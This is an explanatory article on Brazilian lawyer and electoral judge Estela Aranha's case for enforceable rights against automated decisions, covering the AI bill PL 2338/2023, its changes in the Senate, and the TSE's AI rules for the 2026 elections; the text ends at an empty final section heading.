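# Estela Aranha on rights-based AI regulation in Brazil and at the UN

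## Estela Aranha's career and the path of Brazil's AI bill

Estela Aranha is a Brazilian lawyer who argues that people need enforceable rights against the AI systems that affect them. She thinks a law that only places duties on companies, based on how dangerous their products are, would leave Brazilians without protections that Europeans already have.

Aranha helped write this idea into PL 2338/2023, Brazil's general AI bill ("the AI bill"), as a member of the Commission of Jurists, a group of legal experts the Senate appointed in 2022 to draft it. The Senate passed the AI bill in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, has not yet voted on it. Since 2025 Aranha has been a justice of the Superior Electoral Court (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, TSE), which writes the rules for Brazilian elections and judges election cases.

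### Public posts

Aranha worked on data protection at the Rio de Janeiro section of the Brazilian bar association before moving into AI. She joined the Commission of Jurists in 2022. In 2023, the first year of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's present government, she became special adviser on digital rights at the Ministry of Justice and Public Security, and she was later the ministry's Secretary of Digital Rights. She was still special adviser on 26 October 2023, according to the transcript of a Senate hearing, Senado Federal's *11ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023). She left the ministry in early 2024, so her time as Secretary was short. She then worked as an adviser in the Presidency.

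Her international work overlapped with these posts. She came to the October hearing straight from a Latin American and Caribbean meeting on AI in Chile, and she told the senators that the United Nations would launch a committee that day to advise its Secretary-General on AI. This was the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which had 39 members, including Aranha, and finished its work in September 2024.

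The TSE has seven justices: three from the Supreme Federal Court, two from the Superior Court of Justice, and two lawyers whom the president appoints from lists that the Supreme Federal Court draws up. Aranha holds one of the lawyers' seats. In *Quem é a ministra do TSE que provocou cancelamento do debate*, a newspaper profile published during a dispute over one of her rulings, Amantéa (2026) reports that Lula appointed her on the recommendation of Flávio Dino, who was minister of justice when Aranha was a special adviser at the ministry. She was still on the court on 26 November 2026, when Mendes (2026) reported on her in *Ministra do TSE relata ataques* for the legal news site JOTA. She set out her case most fully at two Senate hearings, on 26 October 2023 and 3 December 2024, before she became a judge.

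### Risk-based and rights-based regulation

Risk-based regulation places duties on the developers and users of AI that increase with the danger of the use. Marcela Mattiuzzo, who spoke for Ibrac, an institute for competition, consumer and trade law, at the 2023 hearing, described it as regulation that varies with what each system does or was designed to do. A program that sorts holiday photographs would carry hardly any duties, while a company that used a program to screen job applicants might have to test it for bias, document how it works and put a person in charge of it. The European Union's AI Act takes this approach.

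Rights-based regulation starts with the people affected by a system. Suppose a bank's software refuses someone a loan. Under a rights-based law, that person can demand the reasons and ask for a human to review the decision, whatever risk class the software falls into. The applicant can also bring a claim if those rights are breached. A breach of a risk-based duty is primarily a matter between the company and a regulator, so an applicant who suspects unfair treatment may have to wait for the regulator to look into it.

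A legislature can use both, and Aranha, speaking as one of the drafters, told the senators that the Commission of Jurists had done so. Mattiuzzo thought that no other country had written specific rights for affected people into an AI law. Aranha said the EU had less need to because its AI Act could leave rights to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which already included human review and some guarantees of due process. She said Brazil had no such set of rights to fall back on. Her description fitted the European draft of October 2023, but the Act adopted in 2024 includes a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rest on high-risk systems.

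Brazil does have a privacy law, the Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados (LGPD). Congress passed it in 2018, using the GDPR as its main model, and it came into force in 2020. It covers both companies and public bodies. Anyone who handles personal data needs one of the legal grounds listed in the law, such as consent or the performance of a contract, and people can ask to see the data held about them, correct it and in some cases have it deleted. A data protection authority, the ANPD, supervises compliance and can impose fines. Under Article 20, people can request a review of a decision that affects their interests if it was based solely on automated processing of personal data. The article originally required a human reviewer, but a 2019 amendment removed that requirement, so a company may now answer the request with a second automated check. Aranha's claim that Brazil lacked the European rights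 is therefore too broad if it means that the country had none of them, but it is correct about human review, the one right she named.

### From principles to rights

PL 21/2020, an attempt at a general AI law that preceded the AI bill, began in the Chamber of Deputies and passed there in 2021. It consisted mostly of aims and principles, with few specific duties. In 2023, Mattiuzzo placed it at one end of the Brazilian debate, where people thought that a country without a worked-out AI strategy should settle its goals first and leave detailed rules for later. She pointed out that Canada had begun its strategic discussion in 2017 and the EU had had a coordinated plan since 2018, whereas Brazil's strategy still lacked a great deal of detail. People at the other end wanted specific rules early, because such rules would shape how the technology developed.

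Patrícia Peck, who heads the iStart institute for digital ethics, also argued to the senators for a short law, because technology changes faster than legislatures can write and a detailed text ages quickly. Peck said that many of the more than 21 countries that had regulated some aspect of AI had started with a limited part of the subject. Peck added that the LGPD already prohibited discriminatory uses of data, and that the new law could build on it. But Fernanda Rodrigues of Iris, a research centre on internet and society, thought principles were insufficient for harms that were already occurring, and called the choice between innovation and regulation a false one.

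Aranha's own objection to a law of principles was that almost everyone already agrees with non-discrimination, transparency, accountability and human autonomy, so listing them settles little. Courts also interpret the same principle differently across countries. Her example was freedom of expression, which means different things in the United States, Europe and Brazil. She said the difficult part was finding mechanisms to turn principles into binding requirements for the people who develop and use AI. She wanted a central general law with basic guarantees, more detailed rules for particular sectors, and self-regulation as a supplement. She also recalled that governments around the world had mostly abstained from strong regulation during the first wave of digitalisation, and she saw a widespread wish not to repeat this.

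Her argument is persuasive against a law that contains only principles. It is less persuasive against Peck's position, because a short law can still contain a few binding obligations. Peck proposed some, including a duty on developers to make AI systems identify themselves as artificial.

### The Commission of Jurists

After PL 21/2020 reached the Senate, its president created the Commission of Jurists by Act No. 4 of 2022 to help prepare a substitute, a new text that would replace the bills under discussion. The commission had 18 members, all lawyers or legal scholars. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a justice of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor and data protection specialist, was its rapporteur, the member who writes the report. Several other members, including Aranha, also came from data protection, which helps explain why the draft resembles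 a privacy law in giving claims to individuals.

The commission worked through 2022 and delivered its final report in December. Its members wrote the draft collectively, so each article does not necessarily reflect Aranha's personal opinion. She has personally defended combining risk classes with rights.

### The Senate, 2023 to 2024

Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the commission's draft as PL 2338/2023 in May 2023. The Senate set up a temporary committee and gave it up to 120 days to examine the bill alongside the competing ones. Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur, said at the October hearing that the law would have to be "precise, minimalist and living", because the subject could change completely from one meeting to the next.

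The 120-day period stretched to well over a year. The official history of the bill, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), shows that much of the bargaining came at the end. Gomes read out a revised report on 4 July 2024, and five days later the committee postponed its decision after Senator Marcos Rogério asked it to. In September the committee held another hearing, on self-regulation and good practice, where the speakers included representatives of an American technology industry council and Brazil's National Confederation of Industry. Gomes presented a further version on 28 November, and senators filed 47 amendments on 2 December alone.

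The version of 28 November incorporated 29 amendments in part. The one the committee approved on 5 December incorporated 58 in part and 27 in full. The bill that left the committee therefore differed noticeably from the jurists' draft, and many of the late changes were made in its last week there.

By the time the full Senate voted on 10 December 2024, senators had proposed another 45 amendments. One senator withdrew 14 of them, and Gomes recommended rejecting the other 31. The Senate approved the substitute. Its official record lists four senators who opposed it: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta, but gives no count of the votes in favour. A second round followed immediately, with no amendments or separate vote. The Senate also archived seven other bills, including PL 21/2020.

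### The Chamber of Deputies, 2025 to 2026

On 17 March 2025 the Senate forwarded its rights-based bill to the Chamber, which had approved a principles-based AI bill in 2021. Under Brazil's constitution, if the Chamber approves the Senate's text unchanged, the bill goes to the president for signature. If the Chamber amends the text, the bill returns to the Senate, which makes the final decision on the amendments.

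The Chamber gave the bill to a special committee, which handles a single bill in place of several standing committees, and Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a Progressistas party deputy for Paraíba, became rapporteur. In December 2025 the federal government proposed a companion bill on the oversight system, the group of public bodies that would supervise AI with the ANPD as coordinator. Under the constitution, only the president may propose laws that assign duties to federal executive bodies. The AI bill had come from a senator, so its provisions on the ANPD were open to challenge in court. A separate bill from the government avoids this problem.

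Ribeiro's report was still unfinished in June 2026, and Hugo Motta, the president of the Chamber, ruled out an early vote (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*). Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported that Motta wanted talks with the Senate before going further. The Senate has the final say, so this was a sensible precaution as well as a delay. By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) pointed out that companies would meanwhile have no general AI law to follow but would face strict and immediate demands from the TSE, the court on which Aranha sits. Ribeiro was still rapporteur in late August (PB Agora, *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital*, 2026).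 On 1 October the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

One of the rights Aranha asked for also appears in a separate bill on the rights of AI consumers. The Science, Technology and Innovation Committee approved that bill in June 2026, though committee approval does not make it law. According to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026), the bill includes human review of automated decisions, the deletion of data and audits against algorithmic discrimination.

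As of 23 November 2026, the AI bill was stalled in the Chamber. In a political column, *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, Leitão (2026) blames a group of deputies close to the large technology companies. Leitão writes that the companies plan to postpone the vote for as long as possible and, when that no longer works, to strip the text and leave risk classes and copyright to later regulation. This is a columnist's interpretation, and Motta's stated reasons (an unfinished report and the need for an agreement with the Senate) could also explain much of the delay. Leitão wrote that the group was also holding up a bill on competition in digital markets. The Chamber has since passed that bill, and Motta welcomed the result on 3 December in Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*. The group's resistance was evidently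 not enough to stop a bill that the president of the Chamber supported.

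## Her case for rights against automated decisions

Aranha made her fullest argument for these rights to the Senate's human rights committee on 3 December 2024, two days before the separate AI committee approved the AI bill. According to the transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), she told the senators that AI's most important effect on human rights was to shift institutions from deciding about people based on causation to deciding based on correlation.

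### From causation to correlation

She used "causation" to mean that a consequence follows from something a person did. Someone who leaves a bill unpaid goes on a debtors' list and cannot get credit. A court punishes a person for an act the prosecution has proved. People know such rules beforehand and can act on them, which society wants them to do because it wants bills paid.

A machine-learning system finds features that tended to occur with an outcome in past cases, then scores new people by how far they share those features. A feature can help predict an outcome without causing it, and it can also be a coincidence. Marcela Mattiuzzo of Ibrac had given the senators an example a year earlier, recorded in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2023). Between 1999 and 2009, the number of people who drowned after falling into a pool rose and fell almost exactly with the number of films featuring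 Nicolas Cage. People see at once that this correlation is meaningless, but a system may not disregard it unless somebody trains it to.

Aranha was concerned about how automated decisions affect the people subject to them. The decision depends on membership of a group, and the person may not know which group. Because the system is opaque, nobody can identify the outdated record or the step that introduced discrimination. Acting differently does not help either, because the person's conduct was not the reason for the result. Due process developed to prove or disprove that somebody did something, and Aranha said she did not know what a person would ask for when a decision rests on correlation.

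She concluded that the law has to spell out procedural rights: to be informed, to get an explanation, to challenge a decision and to have a human review it. In her view, these rights protect guarantees Brazilians already have, such as due process. She thought companies themselves should reduce the risks, and described the rights as the minimum people need when companies fail to.

### The refused loan

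Her main example was credit. A lender may reject someone because of their postcode, which she said already influences which school a Brazilian attends and how they rent a home.

In a hypothetical example, a lender has records of 200 past borrowers, 100 each from postcodes A and B. Five borrowers in A and 20 in B failed to repay. The lender estimates risk with a model that uses only postcodes, and refuses anyone whose risk is above 10%. Ana has never missed a payment, but the lender refuses her because she lives in B, which puts her estimated risk at 20%. The same rule would have excluded the 80 people in B who repaid. Another year of punctual payments would not change Ana's estimated risk, but moving to A would cut it to 5%.

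Suppose 100 people apply from each postcode. In B, 80 are black and 20 are white, and in A the proportions are reversed. The lender then refuses 80 of the 100 black applicants and 20 of the 100 white ones, although its model contains no information about race. Aranha told the senators that deleting skin colour from the data does not solve the problem, because race is a social category and other markers reveal it. She also argued that systems that learn from the past preserve the status quo. In this example, the lender stops lending in B, so it never sees the repayments that might have corrected its estimate.

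Any system that sorts people discriminates in the statistical sense, but the law prohibits only some of that discrimination. For Aranha, the difficulty was finding out whether a particular case was legal.

In another version of her example, a person's credit record was wrong. Brazilian lenders generally consult the same credit bureaus, and she named SPC and Serasa. Suppose, for illustration, that records are wrong about one applicant in 20. If five lenders kept separate records with independent errors, the chance that all five were wrong about a given applicant would be 1 in 3.2 million. If they shared one database, it would be 1 in 20. Aranha said that a person who could not see or challenge such an error might lose access to credit permanently.

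The day before, she had noticed an error spreading this way. By her count, at least 30 newspapers had credited the samba "Aquarela Brasileira" to Martinho da Vila, who recorded it, instead of Silas de Oliveira, who wrote it. She blamed an AI-generated answer in Google's search results, and she expected future systems to learn the mistake from the newspapers.

Of the procedural rights, the right to information would let Ana know before she applied that software would assess her and what kinds of data it used. An explanation would show her which factors counted in her case, such as the postcode or an unpaid bill that was never hers. She could contest the decision to have the false bill removed, or to argue that the lender should look at her own payments. With the right to human review, she could have a person reconsider the refusal.

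This deals well with the wrong record but does much less about the postcode. If the 20% default rate in B is accurate, the lender can explain the refusal truthfully, have an employee confirm it and still refuse. Ana would also need a rule about which conclusions a lender may draw from her data.

### The rights in the original bill

The jurists' draft contained such a rule. At the October 2023 hearing, Aranha said that the Commission of Jurists had set out to regulate the effects of AI on fundamental rights rather than the technology itself. In her closing remarks, she also defended risk-based duties by going through the questions the US Food and Drug Administration asks makers of AI medical devices, including where the training data came from and whether the device performs as well in clinically relevant conditions.

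She derived the rights from older guarantees. She based the right to know in advance about dealings with an AI system on the free development of personality, which she connected with cognitive liberty (roughly, freedom over one's own thinking). Article 7 in the version of the bill that the Senado Federal published in 2023 entitles people to learn, before they use a system or sign a contract, who operates it, what categories of personal data it uses and what part humans play in the decision.

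The principles of due process and human autonomy led to the rights to explanation and contestation. Under Article 8, a company must explain a result within 15 days, a deadline it can extend once. The explanation must be free, be in language the person can understand, and cover the main factors, the data and their source. Article 9 lets people contest results that have relevant legal effects or significantly affect their interests, and correct inaccurate or outdated data. Article 10 adds a right to human review of results with such effects. If human review is demonstrably impossible, the company must find another effective way to reconsider the case. Article 11 requires a human to make the final decision when the consequences are hard to reverse or could endanger someone's life or physical safety.

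Aranha derived the right to non-discrimination, in Article 12, from equality. It covers criteria that look neutral but put a group at a disadvantage, which American lawyers call disparate impact. She argued that machine learning tends to produce biased results unless somebody acts to prevent them. Mattiuzzo gave the example of facial recognition systems, many of which developers had trained mostly on pictures of white Western men. These systems confused black people with one another or failed to recognise them as people. Article 12 still allows companies to treat groups differently if they can show a reasonable and legitimate justification.

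Aranha ended with what she called the "right to reasonable inference". An inference is anything a system concludes about a person from data, for instance that Ana will probably default. In 2019, the Oxford scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt had proposed a right with almost the same name that would require companies to justify certain inferences before using them. The Brazilian version applies after an inference has been used, as part of the right to contest in Article 9. People can challenge a result if the data were unsuitable or abusive for the purpose, if the method was imprecise or statistically unreliable, or if it did not properly consider their individual characteristics.

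The rule about individual characteristics is the bill's best answer to Aranha's question about due process. It lets Ana ask the lender to consider her payment record. But every statistical method leaves something out, and the bill does not specify how much attention to the individual is enough. Courts or regulators would have to decide that case by case.

### European and Brazilian data protection law

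Aranha's comparison with Europe depends on the provisions of two privacy laws, the EU's GDPR and Brazil's LGPD. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company that bases such a decision on a contract or consent must offer human intervention and let the person express a view and challenge the decision. The right to a review in Article 20 of the LGPD expressly includes decisions about credit profiles. Brazilians can also ask for the criteria and procedures behind a decision. If the company refuses because of trade secrets, the ANPD may audit the system for discrimination.

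Brazil therefore already had a limited right to an explanation when Aranha spoke, but no right to human review. A provisional measure had removed the requirement for human review from the LGPD in December 2018, before the law took effect. Congress tried to restore it in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the change and Congress let the veto stand. In his veto message, Bolsonaro argued that human review would make many start-ups' business plans unworkable and interfere with credit risk analysis, which would reduce the supply of loans. Aranha later used examples from credit to show why people need human review.

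The AI bill would have gone further than reversing the veto. The European and Brazilian articles both apply only to decisions made solely by automated means, so a company can try to avoid them by having an employee approve the result. Article 10 of the bill did not require a decision to be solely automated, and it also covered predictions and recommendations. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made the GDPR's rule harder to avoid when it held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

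Two speakers at the 2023 hearing doubted that Brazil needed new rights. Adriana Rollo, of the International Association of Artificial Intelligence, said that the LGPD, the Constitution and other laws already supplied remedies. Rodrigo Badaró, a member of the council that oversees Brazil's public prosecutors, asked whether it might be better to wait for harms to appear, since law usually develops in response to them. The 2019 veto weakens Rollo's argument on human review, because the existing law once included that remedy and no longer does.

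### Credit and criminal law before AI

Aranha draws too sharp a contrast between past decisions based on causes and present ones based on statistics. Lenders scored applicants statistically long before machine learning. Even the debtors' list in her example is partly predictive, since a lender cares about an old unpaid bill mainly because it suggests that the applicant may default again. People can also change the result of a model that includes payment history by how they pay their bills, so her claim that they can do nothing to change it is true of postcodes but not of every factor.

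Brazilian law had adapted to credit scores, too. The Superior Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that scoring was lawful, and in 2015 it issued Súmula 550, a summary of its settled case law. Lenders do not need consumers' consent to use a score, but consumers can ask which personal information counted toward it and where that information came from. The Cadastro Positivo law of 2011, which governs databases of people's payment history, lets consumers learn the main criteria of a risk assessment, subject to trade secrets. They can also challenge wrong entries and request a review of a solely automated decision. The Consumer Protection Code limits negative records to five years.

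So Ana would have had some recourse, and a false debt should not have followed her for life. But none of these laws guarantees her a human reviewer. The Cadastro Positivo law bars information about social and ethnic origin but does not mention postcodes, which can reveal much the same thing.

Her account of criminal law has a similar problem. She told the senators that the Penal Code of 1940 had stopped a person's social surroundings, such as where they live, from influencing the penalty, and that AI would bring this influence back. Yet the 1940 code told judges to consider an offender's record and personality in sentencing, and a 1984 reform added social conduct, in Article 59. Aranha's description fits guilt, which depends on the act, much better than it fits sentencing.

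A Brazilian judge who considers a defendant's social conduct must still give reasons, which the defendant can challenge on appeal. Aranha wanted something comparable for automated decisions. People often cannot see why a system has ranked them badly, and the same score or error can affect them at every lender they try. These problems are enough to support her case for procedural rights, even if decisions were never purely causal.

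### Should the rights depend on risk?

Mattiuzzo raised a more practical objection on behalf of Ibrac. She agreed that duties should vary with risk, but complained that the bill gave the people affected by any system the same rights, with no guidance on adapting those rights to different levels of risk.

Later in the same hearing, Aranha replied that rights are general, but a company's obligations under them must match the impact of the system. She gave the example of transparency at work. If an algorithm sets pay and effectively decides who loses their job, she argued, it has taken the place of the employment contract, and workers, including those without formal employment, must be able to find out what they will earn for a task.

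The 2023 text supports Aranha only in part. The rights to contest a decision and have a human review it applied only if the decision had a relevant legal effect or a significant impact, so they were unlikely to cover a film recommendation. Articles 7 and 8 had no such threshold. Read literally, Article 8 entitled a person to an explanation of a film recommendation within 15 days, including the data behind it. Mattiuzzo was right about this. A sentence tying the detail of an explanation to the importance of the decision would have met her objection while preserving the right for everyone.

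Leonardo Parentoni, a professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, wanted the law to become stricter the more a system replaces human judgment. He wanted little regulation of systems that only make recommendations. He argued that when a phone suggests a restaurant that has paid for the suggestion, the user still decides where to eat. His argument works for restaurants because the person who receives the advice also lives with the choice, but with a credit score, the lender receives the advice and Ana bears the consequences.

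Aranha did not ask for a ban on credit scoring, but others did. Fernanda Rodrigues of Iris recommended a technical note in which a coalition of digital rights groups listed credit scoring among the uses the law should ban.

### What the Senate changed

The Senate moved much closer to Ibrac's position. Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, analysed the committee's text of 5 December 2024 for Data Privacy Brasil, a research organisation that supported the bill. The text keeps some rights for everyone but reserves the rights to explanation, contestation and human review for people affected by high-risk systems.

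| Right | Original bill, May 2023 | Senate text, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | All systems, with a detailed list of what people must receive beforehand | All systems except those solely for cybersecurity and cyber defence; covers interactions with AI and their automated nature |
| Explanation | All systems, within 15 days, extendable once | High-risk systems, within a reasonable time, subject to trade secrets |
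| Contestation | Results with relevant legal effects or a significant impact | High-risk systems |
| Human review | Results with relevant legal effects or a significant impact, unless demonstrably impossible | High-risk systems, depending on context, risk and the state of technology |
| Non-discrimination | All systems | All systems, against unlawful or abusive discrimination |
| Privacy and data protection | All systems | All systems |

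Idec (2024), a Brazilian consumer institute, had opposed this division in May, arguing that the law should guarantee information and explainability for all systems, whatever their risk. It also asked for a specific right to non-discrimination, which the Senate's text does contain.

The change affects Aranha's own example. The 2023 bill listed credit scoring as high-risk, but Zanatta and Rielli's list of high-risk uses in the later text does not include it. Access to essential private services is still on the list, and a borrower could argue that a loan is one. Regulators could also add credit scoring later. Otherwise, the AI bill would give Ana neither an explanation nor a human review, and she would have to rely on the LGPD and the older credit laws.

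The Senate also weakened the definition of indirect discrimination. Under the 2023 wording, a neutral-looking criterion that disadvantaged a group counted as discrimination unless it had a reasonable and legitimate justification. The later wording requires the criterion to be abusive or unlawful. Instead of the lender having to justify its use of postcodes, Ana would now apparently have to show that the practice was abusive or unlawful.

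Renan Kalil, a labour prosecutor, told the December 2024 hearing that an earlier draft had required human review of automated decisions affecting workers, but that the version of 28 November had dropped this requirement. He pointed to drivers and couriers whose platforms suspend them without a clear reason, and who often have to go to court to find out why. Zanatta and Rielli attribute that version's cuts in worker protection to requests from the National Confederation of Industry. The Senate's text still classes systems that manage workers or control access to self-employment as high-risk. A suspended driver could therefore try to use the general right to human review, but would first have to show that the platform's system was high-risk.

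The Chamber has not passed its own version, and civil society groups have meanwhile mostly defended the rights that remain. In *Rol de Direitos* (2025), Coalizão Direitos na Rede called the existence of a list of rights non-negotiable but accepted that the rights could be graded.

Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) proposed adding a right for everyone to object to the use of their personal data for training AI. The LGPD already has a right to object, but the organisation found it largely ineffective because X, LinkedIn and Meta had begun using their users' data for training by default, and the ANPD's efforts had not been enough to deal with this. Aranha's approach could face the same problem, since a right that people can hardly use will not give them the way out she wanted.

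## Her work on platforms and on AI in elections

The rights in the AI bill help people who know about a decision and want to dispute it. In 2023, Aranha's office at the Ministry of Justice faced a harm that such rights could not address, because a child cannot contest a recommendation that shows someone else a video praising a school killer. The ministry responded by placing duties on the platforms. At the TSE, Aranha has applied rules that also consist mostly of duties, while arguing that voters have a right to authenticity.

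### The school attacks of 2023

On 27 March 2023, a 13-year-old pupil stabbed a teacher to death at a state school in São Paulo. On 5 April, a man killed four children at a nursery in Blumenau, in southern Brazil. Threats of further attacks and posts glorifying the killers then spread on social media. According to Brazilian press reports, when the ministry met the companies on 10 April, a Twitter representative argued that accounts with pictures of school attackers did not break its terms of use.

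Two days later Flávio Dino, the minister, signed Ordinance 351/2023 on content that encouraged attacks on schools or glorified those crimes and the people who committed them. It required the ministry's National Consumer Secretariat to investigate whether platforms had met a general duty of safety and care. The secretariat also had to demand reports on what the platforms were doing about this content, and assessments of systemic risk, meaning risk that comes from how a service works, such as how its algorithms choose posts to recommend.

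The ordinance also gave the National Secretariat of Public Security the job of coordinating the transfer of data identifying users from platforms to the authorities, and of advising platforms to block new accounts from internet addresses already linked to illegal activity. The secretariat would also keep a database of illegal files. Platforms could recognise copies by their hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents.

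A Brazilian minister cannot create new legal duties by ordinance, only apply existing laws. The ministry relied mainly on the Consumer Protection Code, which requires services to be safe and lets the authorities fine a company or suspend its service. In the ordinance's preamble, the ministry reasoned that platforms are not neutral towards content because they decide what each user sees and how far a post travels. On this view, a recommendation is part of the company's own service, even when a user wrote the post.

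The difficulty was Article 19 of the Marco Civil, Brazil's 2014 internet law, which generally made a platform liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order to remove it. The ministry could answer that Article 19 concerned liability for particular posts, while the ordinance concerned the safety of the service. That answer works well for risk assessments but less well for removals, because the ordinance also covered "harmful" content, a much wider category than illegal content. The advice on internet addresses was also crude. Mobile operators often give many customers the same address, so following the advice could have blocked people who had done nothing wrong. Those people received far less attention in the ordinance than a refused borrower does in the AI bill.

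### PL 2630/2020 and the "Twitter Files Brazil"

The government wanted a firmer basis in PL 2630/2020, a platform bill known in Brazil as the "fake news bill", which the Senate had passed in 2020. The version before the Chamber in April 2023 required large platforms to assess systemic risks and publish transparency reports, and made them liable for content they were paid to promote. It also required platforms to notify users when they removed their posts and to let them appeal. Aranha supported similar procedural rights for automated decisions.

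The Chamber voted 238 to 192 on 25 April 2023 to treat the bill as urgent. A week later the bill's rapporteur, Orlando Silva, asked for a postponement because he did not have the votes to pass it. Evangelical deputies and supporters of former president Jair Bolsonaro had attacked it as censorship. Silva had already dropped a proposed supervisory body to win support, which left nobody clearly in charge of enforcement. The platforms also campaigned against the bill. Google put a link to a critical article on its Brazilian home page, and the National Consumer Secretariat ordered the company to label the link as advertising or be fined R$1 million for each hour of delay.

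Google had an undisclosed advantage in reaching voters, so a label was a reasonable demand. But the ministry that demanded it was also promoting the bill and threatening to fine the bill's best-known opponent, which made the charge of censorship easier to believe.

Aranha's reasons for regulating AI, such as her wish not to repeat the hands-off approach of the first wave of digitalisation, also apply to platforms. Her point that countries understand freedom of expression differently applies too. Brazilian courts accept restrictions on speech, such as those protecting honour or elections, that American courts would probably strike down. This difference answers critics who apply American law to Brazil, but a Brazilian critic can still object that a particular order was secret, too broad or without a basis in Brazilian law.

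Both sorts of criticism appeared in the "Twitter Files Brazil", internal Twitter emails that the American writer Michael Shellenberger and two Brazilian journalists published in April 2024. Shellenberger alleged that Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Federal Court justice who was then also president of the TSE, had threatened to prosecute Twitter's Brazilian lawyer. Aranha, who had left the ministry by then, replied publicly that the email concerned São Paulo state prosecutors, who wanted data for an organised crime investigation. Shellenberger acknowledged the mistake and apologised. Aranha had refuted one of the most serious allegations, but not the complaint that courts had blocked accounts through sealed orders. A committee of the US House of Representatives published many such orders later that month.

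Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, meanwhile threatened to disobey the court, and on 9 April Arthur Lira, then president of the Chamber, abandoned the text of PL 2630 and announced a working group to start again. The group did not produce a law, but some of the bill's ideas reappeared in 2025. In June the Supreme Federal Court ruled Article 19 partly unconstitutional. Platforms can now be liable for much illegal content once they have been notified of it, even without a court order. Later that year Congress passed a law on protecting children online.

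### The AI rules for the 2026 elections

Election law gives regulators a stronger position, because the TSE can issue binding rules for each campaign. In 2024 it added a labelling duty and a ban on deepfakes to Resolution 23.610/2019. *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), with Kassio Nunes Marques as rapporteur, extended both for the October 2026 general elections. The court adopted the new rules collectively, so they are not a statement of Aranha's own views.

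| Rule | What it covers | Does a label make the content lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling duty | Images or sound made or altered by AI in electoral propaganda | Yes, if the content breaks no other rule |
| Deepfake ban | Synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters a person's image or voice to help or harm a candidacy | No |
| Block around the vote | New AI content using the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure | No |

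The label must be explicit, prominent and accessible, and must say which technology the campaign used. The deepfake ban covers living, dead and fictional people, even if the person shown has agreed. A candidate who breaks it can lose their registration or, if elected, their seat. The block runs from 72 hours before voting ends to 24 hours after, so it lasted from Thursday to Monday around the first round on Sunday 4 October. It covers unpaid posts as well as paid promotion. *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* (Richter, 2026) reports that the court approved the block unanimously.

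A block is understandable because a false recording released on a Saturday night may reach millions of voters before anyone can disprove it. But the rule also stops a campaign from publishing a harmless, clearly labelled cartoon of a candidate, which suggests that the court did not trust labels or fast rulings in the last days before the vote.

The 2026 text also now lets a judge shift the burden of proof, giving reasons, when manipulation is so technically hard to prove that the burden on the complainant would be excessive. The person responsible for the content then has to show how and at what stages they used AI, and that the information is true. Aranha had complained to the Senate that people facing an opaque system cannot find the error in it. Shifting the burden addresses a similar problem, since the maker of a video knows far more about its origin than the person it depicts.

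Platforms must remove some material without waiting for a court, including false attacks on the voting system, incitement to crimes against democracy and political violence against women. They must tell the author why they removed a post and allow an appeal. The author can also ask a court to restore the post, but must prove that it was not illegal.

The rules also bar chatbot providers from letting their chatbots rank or recommend candidates, or express a preference, even when a user asks. In the same decisions, the court allowed spontaneous political expression in universities, schools and social movements before the campaign. Richter presented this as a way to prevent a repeat of censorship in earlier elections.

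### The voter's right to authenticity

In August 2026 Aranha warned about the advance of AI in politics and defended the voter's right to authenticity, according to Meio News' *Ministra do TSE alerta para avanço da IA*. The AI bill contains no right by that name, and the closest it has is the right to know that one is dealing with an AI system.

Authenticity in a campaign could require only that voters know what is real, or it could require that candidates and their supporters really said what they appear to say. A clear label meets the first requirement but not the second, because the statement is still invented. The TSE's rules apply the first to ordinary AI content and the second to deepfakes.

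Voters cannot enforce either version of the right to authenticity in the way that a borrower could demand human review. For now, the right mainly justifies duties that others enforce on voters' behalf. Under the election law of 1997, parties, coalitions, candidates and prosecutors bring complaints about propaganda, while ordinary voters can only report it. The 2026 resolution requires platforms to provide a special reporting tool for candidates and parties, without mentioning voters.

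The court used the narrower idea in a case it decided on 14 August. Lindbergh Farias, a deputy from Lula's Workers' Party (PT), had posted an apparently AI-made video of Lula's team winning a football match. The opposing team included Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, a presidential candidate and the former president's son. The caption linked the Bolsonaros' camp to militias. Bolsonaro's Liberal Party (PL) complained that the video had no AI label. The party counted about 30,600 views of the post.

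In the TSE's *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), all seven justices, including Aranha, upheld an order to remove the post within 24 hours. André Mendonça, the rapporteur, wrote that satire and harsh criticism deserve strong protection, but that these figures looked real enough to confuse some viewers. Farias could repeat the criticism with a label. Mendonça refused the PL's requests to block copies automatically and to warn other platforms, because these measures might restrict journalism or legitimate comment.

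Floriano de Azevedo Marques agreed with the result but argued that attributing invented words to someone for electoral purposes is illegal whether or not anyone is likely to believe them. Aranha did not write a separate opinion, so her vote supports removing realistic unlabelled content but does not show that she shared his broader position.

### The AI-generated Jair Bolsonaro

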